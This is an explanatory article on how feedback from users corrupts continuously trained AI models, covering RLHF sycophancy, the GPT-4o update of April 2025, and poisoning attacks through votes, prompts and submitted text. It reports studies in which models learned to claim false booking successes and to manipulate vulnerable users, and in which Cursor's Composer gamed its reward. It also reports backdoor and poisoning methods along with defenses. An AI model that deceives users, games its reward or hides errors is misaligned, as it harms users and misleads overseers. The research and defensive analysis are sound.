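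Copying is probably more harmful where experts are scarce and the right answer is unusual. Bürger and Chory describe a rare Colorado paintbrush, *Castilleja puberula*, for which the algorithm often suggests one of two more common species. Many of its records never become Research Grade. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* reports that users validate misidentifications suggested by the AI, which typically proposes European or North American species even for animals in Brazil. Location data can make this worse. In the Canadian tests in *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants*, a more precise location led the software to misidentify more of the plants that were not established in the area. The product a × g could therefore exceed 1 for a few rare or newly arrived species while the platform-wide average stayed low.

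### Model collapse

Errors can also accumulate without amplification when a model trains only on its own output, an effect called model collapse. Suppose an analyst estimates an average from n measurements, generates n artificial measurements around that estimate, discards the originals, and estimates the average again from the artificial ones. If the measurements have variance σ², each round adds a new sampling error with variance σ²/n. After k rounds the variance of the estimate is k × σ²/n, which grows without limit as k increases.

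The result changes if the analyst keeps the original measurements and adds each new batch to them. The new batch in round k then makes up only 1/k of the data, so it adds σ²/(n × k²) to the variance. The total stays below about 1.65 × σ²/n, however many rounds follow. For an identification app, this is a reason to keep labels that people gave before the app began making suggestions. Keeping them limits the build-up of random error, but it doesn't correct the wrong names that users have since copied from the app.

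### Ratings that favour agreement

Chatbot users rate the model's answers, though they seldom submit them as their own. If users prefer answers that agree with them, preference tuning makes the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the condition for this. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference tuning with a reward model.) Let s be 1 if an answer endorses the user's stated belief and 0 if not, and let r be the reward model's score. The direction in which tuning moves the model depends on the covariance of s and r across the answers that the model gave before tuning. Because s is either 1 or 0,

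Cov(s, r) = p(1 − p) × (average r of agreeing answers − average r of the others)

where p is the share of answers that agree. Sycophancy starts to rise whenever agreeing answers score higher on average, even if many individual disagreeing answers score well.

Continuous retraining can compound a small gap in scores. Suppose 20% of answers agree with the user, and each of these scores 0.5 higher than the rest. In the standard formulation, tuning multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At a tuning strength of 1, the odds of an agreeing answer rise by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 29%. If the developer starts each new round from the latest checkpoint and the gap stays the same, the share rises to 40% and then to 53%. The usual penalty for moving far from the starting model gives less protection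 if the developer replaces that model in every cycle.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found experimentally that such reward gaps were common and made behaviour drift in every configuration tried. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, and derives the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from increasing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

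According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated their effect.

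The fault got past several release checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company chose to rely on the positive test results over the expert testers' impressions.

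The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use, and the update introduced a reward based on thumbs ratings. If training makes answers more pleasing but less accurate, a test of whether users are pleased will show an improvement. The testers' impressions, though vague, were a different kind of evidence.

OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret advice they liked at first, but some users keep liking an agreeable model. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000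 people, still used GPT-4o every day shortly before its planned retirement on February 13, 2026. Some of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold.

### Models that learn whom to mislead

The April update flattered all its users in the same way, which is one reason OpenAI noticed within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on ratings can also produce harm that few users see. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they updated the model using the highest-rated conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated as negative examples, then collected new conversations from it. They continued until ratings stopped rising.

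In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket or a table, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to report a successful booking instead. In another, users talked about personal problems such as addiction and gave good ratings when the model supported what they wanted to do. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

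Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could see notes about each user from earlier conversations. It learned to encourage the gameable users and gave everyone else proper advice. In one example, the trained model received the same message twice, from a chef who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When the notes described the chef as independent, the model offered to help explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

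Training can teach a model to give harmful encouragement to vulnerable users even if they are only 2% of all users, because a model that can recognize them loses no approval from the other 98%. If the encouragement raises approval among vulnerable users from 40% to 90%, overall approval rises by one point, and a developer who looks only at the average sees a small improvement.

Standard tests also missed the change. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples during training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. This helped in several settings, but in the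 booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for example by telling someone who was nervous about subtitles that a whole film festival would be tiring.

These experiments stack the odds in favour of manipulation. The simulated ratings were the main target of training, whereas OpenAI combines many reward signals, and the notes described each user's character plainly. When Williams and colleagues made the clues subtler in follow-up tests with 50% gameable users, the model could often still learn to tell the groups apart, though in some versions with more difficulty. They accept that their simulated users don't represent real ones in every setting, and argue that a small minority who rate this way is enough. That seems plausible for personal advice, where people sometimes want permission more than an opinion. (Some users might also rate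 dishonestly on purpose, which is a form of poisoning.)

### Cursor's two incidents

Programmers can often see when an assistant has failed them, which should make their reactions harder to exploit. Cursor, which can update its coding model Composer several times a day, still ran into two cases of such exploitation.

Cursor's model Composer works partly through tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. By making an invalid call on a hard task, the model could therefore avoid a bad score for failing, and it learned to do this on tasks where it was likely to fail. The filtering introduced selection bias because the discarded examples were disproportionately failures. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

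The second problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function.

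Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes cheating easier to catch. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts that score. Real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each attempt to cheat effectively becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition produces a better model.

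The argument is sound as far as it goes, but that condition failed in both incidents. Staff also caught the excessive questions by watching the editing rate, which measures the model's behaviour, rather than through a user complaint. Users are best at exposing faults that show up quickly, such as a program that won't run. They are worse at exposing a security hole that nobody finds for a year, and can rarely expose a false booking confirmation before the traveller reaches the hotel.

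### Thanks for failed work

A model can also be trained on its own failures, even when nobody prefers bad work, if the developer's software mistakes those failures for successes. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this in 127 simulated deployments that lasted up to a year. Most used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, as an assistant in a simulated online shop. The model attempted 30 requests a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts had gone well enough to use as training data. Each night, the training software used those attempts to update a small set of weights added to the model, and the updated model handled the next day's requests.

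The first experiment compared ways of judging. The scores are averages out of 100 on shopping tasks that the model never trained on.

| Who judged the attempts | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's own record of the true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

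The models that judged themselves improved quickly at first, so a developer who tested for only one week would have concluded that self-judging worked. Without the user's reaction, they averaged 55 on day 7 and then lost about half of that. In a year-long version with the user's reaction, scores peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a model trained on true outcomes finished the year at 61. Three other designs for the added weights did not stop the decline, including two that froze what the model had learned earlier.

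Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model that was given the user's reaction but not the assistant's work. With users who reacted as real people often do, the second version of this judge scored politeness as approval. In one case, the assistant had bought nothing and the user said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving, which the judge gave its top score. Three of five deployments fell to scores of 0 to 3 after learning from one to three such reactions on the first night.

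A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. It counted 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also counted fewer plain acceptances as success, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five deployments scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to what training on true outcomes achieved. The fifth collapsed after a single misread give-up. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the model trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline.

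Even a judge that interprets users' words correctly can accept bad training data if the users don't know what the assistant did. In a customer-service test, the assistant had to change bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customers couldn't see. Customers sincerely thanked it after it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. The judge interpreted their words correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted for training were failures. The larger of the two models tested, with 1.7 billion weights, went from completing 23% of tasks to 4% in 30 days.

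Training on customers' thanks doesn't explain all of that fall. The same model dropped to 13% when it trained only on true successes, because most of these were airline tasks and it got worse at the other kinds of task. With three deployments of each type, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference is clearer on airline tasks, where deployments trained on true outcomes all ended at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions averaged 2%.

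Among the 97 two-week shopping deployments that learned anything, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Excluding the deployments judged by true outcomes weakens the correlation to −0.61. The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 shopping deployments with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything.

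All of these results come from very small models and simulated users, and Kongsilp wrote the rules for how the shopping user behaved. The models also learned only crude behavior. The assistant bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks with true outcomes, but the quality of its purchases hardly changed. A collapse meant it had stopped buying. One bad lesson is unlikely to ruin a large chatbot that trains on millions of ratings. However, the problem of the unseen database doesn't depend on model size, because a bigger model still can't learn from a customer's thanks what the customer didn't know.

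### Ways to break the loops

The most direct remedy for copied suggestions is to collect blind labels, which people give without seeing the model's answer. An identification app could hide its suggestions for a random share of photographs. If users name the model's first choice for 85% of photographs when they can see it and 60% when they can't, showing it raises agreement by 25 percentage points. Some of those users will have learned the right name from the suggestion, so the developer also needs experts to check a sample before treating the whole increase as harmful copying.

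Blind labels improve training as well as measurement. In the toy model with 80% copying, hiding suggestions for a quarter of all labels would cut the copied share to 60%, and the error would settle at 7.1% instead of 25%. If the people who would have copied are wrong 10% of the time on their own, the error would settle at 10.7%, still less than half the original. Blind labels are even more valuable in the test set, where copied names hide the model's errors.

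Users who answer without seeing the model's suggestion lose its help. Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science*, compared two web tools for identifying 22 British species of bumblebee. Both let users select features such as the stripes on the thorax, and one also showed the model's three most likely species, which changed as the user selected features. People and model both became significantly more accurate when they exchanged information, but could still reach different answers. A statistical combination of the two answers was more accurate than either alone. Those users had seen the predictions, so their answers weren't blind. An app can collect a blind answer and still help the user by asking for the user's own answer first, saving it, and then showing the suggestion.

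A tool that suggests code could withhold its suggestion at a few random points and record what the programmer writes there. A chatbot developer could hire people to rate answers. Williams and colleagues note that a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses as it can with a user whose history it has access to. Paid raters can still miss hidden errors, and they may prefer agreeable answers too.

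A system can record whether a suggestion was on screen without any extra work from users. iNaturalist's icon shows when someone chose a suggestion, but it misses users who read the list and typed the same name. A fuller record would include the species displayed, their order, the version of the model and whether the user had already entered a name. The developer could then give less weight to labels that repeat a displayed suggestion, or exclude them from training for species on which the model is known to be weak. Excluding all such labels would discard many correct ones and introduce a selection bias towards photographs on which users and the model disagree.

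A frozen judge, whose weights stay fixed while the main model learns, keeps the standard of judgement from changing with the model. Kongsilp's first separate judge interpreted 82.6% of a fixed set of reactions correctly on the first day and 82.8% two weeks later. But a frozen judge also keeps its blind spots, and the main model can learn to exploit them during training. The GPT-4o-mini filter in the booking experiment was also fixed, and the model learned a form of manipulation that the filter let through. A developer therefore has to keep comparing the judge's verdicts with outcomes established in some other way, particularly after the model's behaviour has changed.

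Kongsilp suggests relying more on what users do than on what they say, since a shopper who politely gives up still doesn't buy anything. Returns and cancellations can also reveal faults that the user couldn't see at first. But they take days or weeks to arrive, and by then a developer that releases a new checkpoint every five hours will have trained many times on the thanks users gave before they could see the fault.

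## Deliberate poisoning through ordinary user accounts

Some users train an assistant badly by accident, for example by thanking it for an order it got wrong, and others do it on purpose. Deliberate attackers don't need access to the developer's computers, because their contributions reach the training data in the same way as everyone else's. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training procedure. An ordinary account allows only data poisoning.

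An attacker's influence depends largely on how much of a logged exchange (x, y, f) they control. Someone who only votes controls the feedback, f. Someone who also writes the prompt, x, controls both, but the model still writes the answer, y. A user who submits corrections, code or labelled photographs controls the text or label that the model learns to reproduce. Running many accounts increases the attacker's influence in each case and gets around limits on how much one account can contribute.

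### Votes alone

An attacker who only votes can reward or punish answers that the model already gives. The easiest targets are therefore qualities that vary from answer to answer, such as length. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a dishonest annotator who reverses the ranking of some pairs of answers. By selecting which pairs to reverse, they made a model write longer answers, which cost more to generate, without weakening its safety training. They also planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, a word in the user's question triggered a longer answer. Ordinary users would find these attacks harder than an annotator would, because they vote only on their own chats and can't search a whole dataset for the most useful pairs.

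Planting a specific falsehood by voting alone would be very slow. Suppose a model makes a certain false claim once in every thousand answers on a subject. A voter who wanted to upvote that claim 200 times would need to ask roughly 200,000 questions.

### Prompts and votes

An attacker who writes the prompts as well as rating the answers can make a false answer appear far more often. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested how much a user could change a model with only a chat box and rating buttons. They designed prompts that made the model about equally likely to give a true answer or a false one chosen by the attacker, who upvotes the false answer when it appears.

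The balance matters because nobody can upvote an answer that never appears, and if the model always gives the false answer, training has nothing left to increase. In a simplified model with only two possible answers, the average effect of one upvoting attempt is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the false answer. The product is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so a balanced prompt makes each attempt about 250 times as effective. The prompt should also resemble the questions that other people will ask, since the attack works only if the false answer carries over from the attacker's contrived prompt to an ordinary one.

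Hillel and colleagues first checked that models would follow such prompts. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it 47% and 68% of the time. In the main experiments, they trained Zephyr on 2,000 items of feedback, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. They used KTO, a training method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. They then questioned the model without the attacker's prompts.

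One target was an invented animal. Before training, Zephyr answered 5% of two-option questions by choosing the claim that the animal existed. After training, this rose to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question people would later ask. For false financial news, the share of false choices rose from 34% to 81%. A third attack favoured code that skips a security check on the website a program connects to, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. The poisoned model wrote such code in 60% of its answers to open programming requests.

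The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer relying on such a test would miss the attack. Attackers who could write the answers themselves did even better, getting the model to choose the false claim in 97% of two-option questions and to state it in 93% of open answers.

Hillel and colleagues then varied the amounts of poisoned and clean feedback. With 100 poisoned items and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The chatbot in the earlier worked example received 10,000 ratings from a million chats, so one determined user could poison about the same proportion of its feedback by casting 100 votes.

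### What the MIT experiment leaves open

Several of these percentages are less alarming than they look. A model that picks at random between two options is wrong half the time, so 51% suggests that Zephyr had stopped rejecting the invented animal, not that it consistently treated it as real. For financial news, the attack raised the rate by 39 percentage points, from 34% to 73%. The rate started at 34% because small models already tend to make things up about markets.

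The invented facts also seldom surfaced when the model answered in its own words. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 items, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, and the model's open answers reverted to its earlier knowledge for both the invented animal and the financial news. False content appeared only in a preliminary test, in 16% of answers, when 5,000 of 10,000 items were poisoned. To match that share, an attacker would have to supply half of all the feedback. People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the rarity of false content in open answers is probably the most important limit on the attack.

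Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily to prefer output it can already write than to assert claims that contradict its knowledge. If so, the behaviours most vulnerable to poisoning are those where the model can already produce a bad version that looks almost as natural as the good one.

The training method also made a large difference. DPO, a preference-tuning method, learns from pairs of answers by raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Under DPO, the same poisoned data produced the false claim in 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open answers. The 11% is far below the 51% or 65% under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable.

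*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its experiments poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. Models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. DPO gives no general protection, though. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 2% of the pairs made three image-interpreting models give misleading answers about healthy food in 48.5% to 97% of tests. That attacker picked the most effective pairs from a pool of candidates, which a person pressing buttons in a chat window can't do.

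The logs were simulated, and both poisoned models were small. In most of the experiments, a single user would have had to supply a tenth of all feedback. Commercial developers may also have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues could not test. The study shows that votes can change more than a model's tone, but it does not estimate how many votes an attacker would need against a large commercial chatbot.

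### Submitted text

Contributors who write the training text themselves, like the programmers using Tencent's code-suggestion tool, don't have to get the model to produce it first. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs and whether that amount grows with the model's size.

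Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

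Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Updating a chatbot with its users' text is more like fine-tuning than training from scratch.

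Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the backdoors in the main experiments as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that make a model safe and helpful. When they planted a backdoor that switched the model's language and then continued training on clean text, the backdoor's success rate slowly declined.

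An attacker can also reach a model without an account with its developer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) presents a method for tracking whether text planted on web pages gets through crawling, extraction and filtering into the training data. If a platform trains on its own users' posts, an attacker who posts there can skip the crawling step.

### Why dilution fails

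In an average, honest ratings outweigh a few dishonest ones. If 1,000 people give an app one star and 100,000 give it five, the average falls only from 5 to 4.96, because every honest rating counts against the dishonest ones.

Training a language model works differently because most of its examples concern unrelated subjects. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while clean feedback mostly pushes in directions that have nothing to do with the false claim. A toy calculation makes the point, using log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. For the false claim,

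change in log-odds = n_p × g_p + n_c × g_c

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and g_p and g_c are their average effects. Suppose the model makes the claim 5% of the time and each poisoned example adds 0.03 to the log-odds. A hundred of them raise the rate from 5% to 51%. If the clean examples are about recipes and tax forms, g_c is close to zero, and it makes no difference whether there are 1,000 or 10,000 of them. But if 100 clean examples deal with the same claim and each pushes just as hard the other way, the rate returns to 5%. What protects the model is the amount of honest data on the attacker's subject, so the rarest subjects are the least protected.

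The formula is only an approximation, because examples interact and the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model limits how much any one example can change the model. Theory also gives some reason to doubt that a small number of poisoned examples is enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis by Nika and colleagues showing that an attacker who adds poisoned comparisons to a fixed set of preference data may need a large number of them. The number probably depends on how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to change, and making the model write gibberish after a rare phrase changes almost nothing else.

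### Clean data that strengthens poison

Under some conditions, clean data makes an attack stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German words, and each request for a list came from a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists. The copy never answered any user in German, including Michael.

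Next they mixed in 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Extra training time doesn't explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for just as many steps produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

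Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, number lists and the name Michael always occur together, so training could link German to either one. It links German to the number lists because they are more prominent and require a smaller change to the weights. Ordinary questions contain no number lists, so the German never appears. The clean data contains number lists without the tendency towards German, so only the name can explain it.

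They express this in a simple regression model. The share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values they chose as an illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03. The formula also shows why an attacker still needs a minimum amount of poison. With 100 poisoned lists and the same clean data, L is only 0.06. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B began to learn the behaviour from about 500.

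The effect also occurs with images. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". When the patch appeared on digits from a group they had never poisoned, the classifier misread 9.8% of them as sevens. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled examples of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

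Unrelated data therefore does not produce the effect in most of these tests, and the effect disappears without a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number experiment, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine versions they tried. The experiments also used small models and poison built for the purpose. But user-contributed data naturally contains the kind of contrast the effect depends on. If an attacker's trigger were the name of a product, honest requests for the same kind of help with other products would serve the same role as the clean lists. A developer who tested the attacker's contributions separately from the honest ones might find no effect.

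### Attacks that span several rounds of training

Testing each round of training separately can also miss an attack. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then on preferences. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned one or both stages so that a trigger phrase would make the model comply with harmful requests. They used four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

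The first stage had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refused a harmful request. Replacing 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, with harmful answers was enough to make the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference tuning then made the backdoor inactive without removing it, and poisoned preference data could bring it back. Most developers would miss this and consider the problem solved, because the tuning reduced the trigger's success rate to nearly zero.

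For the smallest model, tuned with DPO, the results were as follows.

| Refusals poisoned in the first stage | Preference pairs poisoned in the second | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and third rows as equal budgets of 1.5%. This is questionable because the percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples. The gain from 92.8% to 100% is also modest. Preference tuning with a separate reward model gave a clearer result. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons that trained the reward model had almost no effect by itself, but in larger models it preserved a backdoor from the first stage. Even the combined attack failed on the smallest model.

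Poisoning both stages worked when they used the same trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers with different triggers, their attacks did not strengthen each other, and the later one had more influence. A clean round of DPO between the two stages also suppressed the first backdoor enough that poisoning the reward model afterwards did not restore it.

Continuously learning systems draw on the same accounts in every cycle. Someone who submits corrections this month and votes next month could therefore poison both stages. These results suggest that such an attacker would have to keep contributing, because rounds of clean data weaken what came before. (Removing poison after training is a separate problem.)

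### Many accounts and federated learning

In a Sybil attack, one person runs many accounts to gain influence. These attacks can also exploit systems that give trusted contributors more weight. The best evidence on how much damage a given share of hostile accounts can do comes from federated learning. In this method, each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word.

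Early research made federated learning look very fragile. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected that the leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of participants. For an app with a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. The researchers repeated the attacks with more realistic numbers of compromised participants, using simple averaging and no defence. The table shows the shared model's accuracy in percent.

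| Task | No attack | 0.1% of devices train on poisoned data | 0.01% of devices send manipulated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Small photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Poisoned data reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. Manipulated weight updates did more damage with a tenth as many devices, but someone using a chat window can't send them. With simple defences, even attacks from 1% of devices reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Limiting how much data each device could contribute was highly effective against poisoned data.

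These results are reassuring about sabotage but provide little evidence about planting a false claim, because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, which try to make the model worse at everything. All the honest data affects a model's general accuracy, so it counteracts that kind of attack much as honest ratings offset dishonest ones in an average, but few honest examples counteract a backdoor.

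Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors under similarly realistic conditions. Between 1% and 10% of devices were hostile, the server chose participants at random, and devices differed in their data, speed and connections. Random selection is a serious obstacle for attackers. If the server picks 10 of 100 devices in each round, an attacker has to control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four picked nearly every time.

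Attacks that had succeeded almost everywhere in idealized tests now worked on some datasets and failed on others, and their success often fluctuated between rounds. Some also reduced the model's normal accuracy. One attack often succeeded on shopping records, but it made normal accuracy collapse, which any operator would notice. On images and text, however, several attacks still worked well. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors are a real threat, but less uniform and less stable than the literature suggests.

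A chatbot developer gets only part of this protection. Its users can't manipulate the weights directly, but if it trains on every vote it receives, an attacker doesn't have to be randomly selected to take part. The federated results are a good reason to distrust attack figures that assume a large hostile minority, but they don't refute Hillel and colleagues' result, in which attackers targeted a single subject with 100 poisoned items among 10,000 clean ones, about 1% of the data.

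### Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the most famous case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is a poor example of poisoned training. Microsoft released Tay in 2016 for 18- to 24-year-olds on social media. According to the BBC's *Tay*, it was soon denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. The company apologized and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

However, the technology site Neowin reported that some of Tay's hateful tweets came from a function that let users tell it to repeat what they had said. Repeating a sentence doesn't require learning from it, so those tweets are not evidence that users had changed the underlying model. The incident does show how quickly hostile users can organize against a public system.

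### Gmail's spam filter

Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google security researcher Bursztein (2018) describes advanced groups of spammers who try to shift the filter's boundary in their favour by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any succeeded.

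The spammers controlled the messages, the votes and enough accounts to report on a large scale. Unlike the attacker in the MIT experiment, they faced clean data that counteracted theirs, because honest people who receive the same message can report it as spam. Bursztein still advises developers to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, for instance by capping each user's examples, which is essentially the limit that worked for Shejwalkar and colleagues.

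Attackers can also use votes to harm other people. Bursztein describes users of the message board 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app in 2017, and a black-market post about using Google to eliminate a competitor. Some attackers promote innocent people's content with fake approval, either to hide their own activity among it or to get those people punished. A developer who assumes that whoever benefits from fake votes arranged them can therefore punish the victim.

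### False records in citizen science

Fabricated wildlife records are much older than online platforms. From the 1890s until 1930, collectors reported an extraordinary number of rare birds from around Hastings, on the south coast of England. In 1962 the journal British Birds published an investigation that included a statistical comparison with neighbouring areas, and ornithologists rejected hundreds of the records. Suspicion fell on George Bristow, a local taxidermist who could sell rare specimens to collectors. Any one of the birds could have been a genuine stray, so the suspected fraud was noticeable only in the accumulated records.

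An invented eBird sighting is harder to expose than a prank on iNaturalist, such as a pupil's picture of a classmate labelled as an ape. But if nobody else reviews an iNaturalist record, two accounts can be enough to make it Research Grade, and the site's model may then train on the wrong name.

### What attackers want

Spammers, who want money, can afford many accounts, try again after failing, and prefer changes that ordinary users don't notice. Someone who poisons a coding assistant to write insecure programs would have similar reasons to stay hidden, and that attack is the most worrying of those Hillel and colleagues tried because it succeeded 60% of the time. False financial news could also be profitable, but only if it reached people at the right moment, which is difficult to arrange for an attacker who doesn't know when the next checkpoint will appear.

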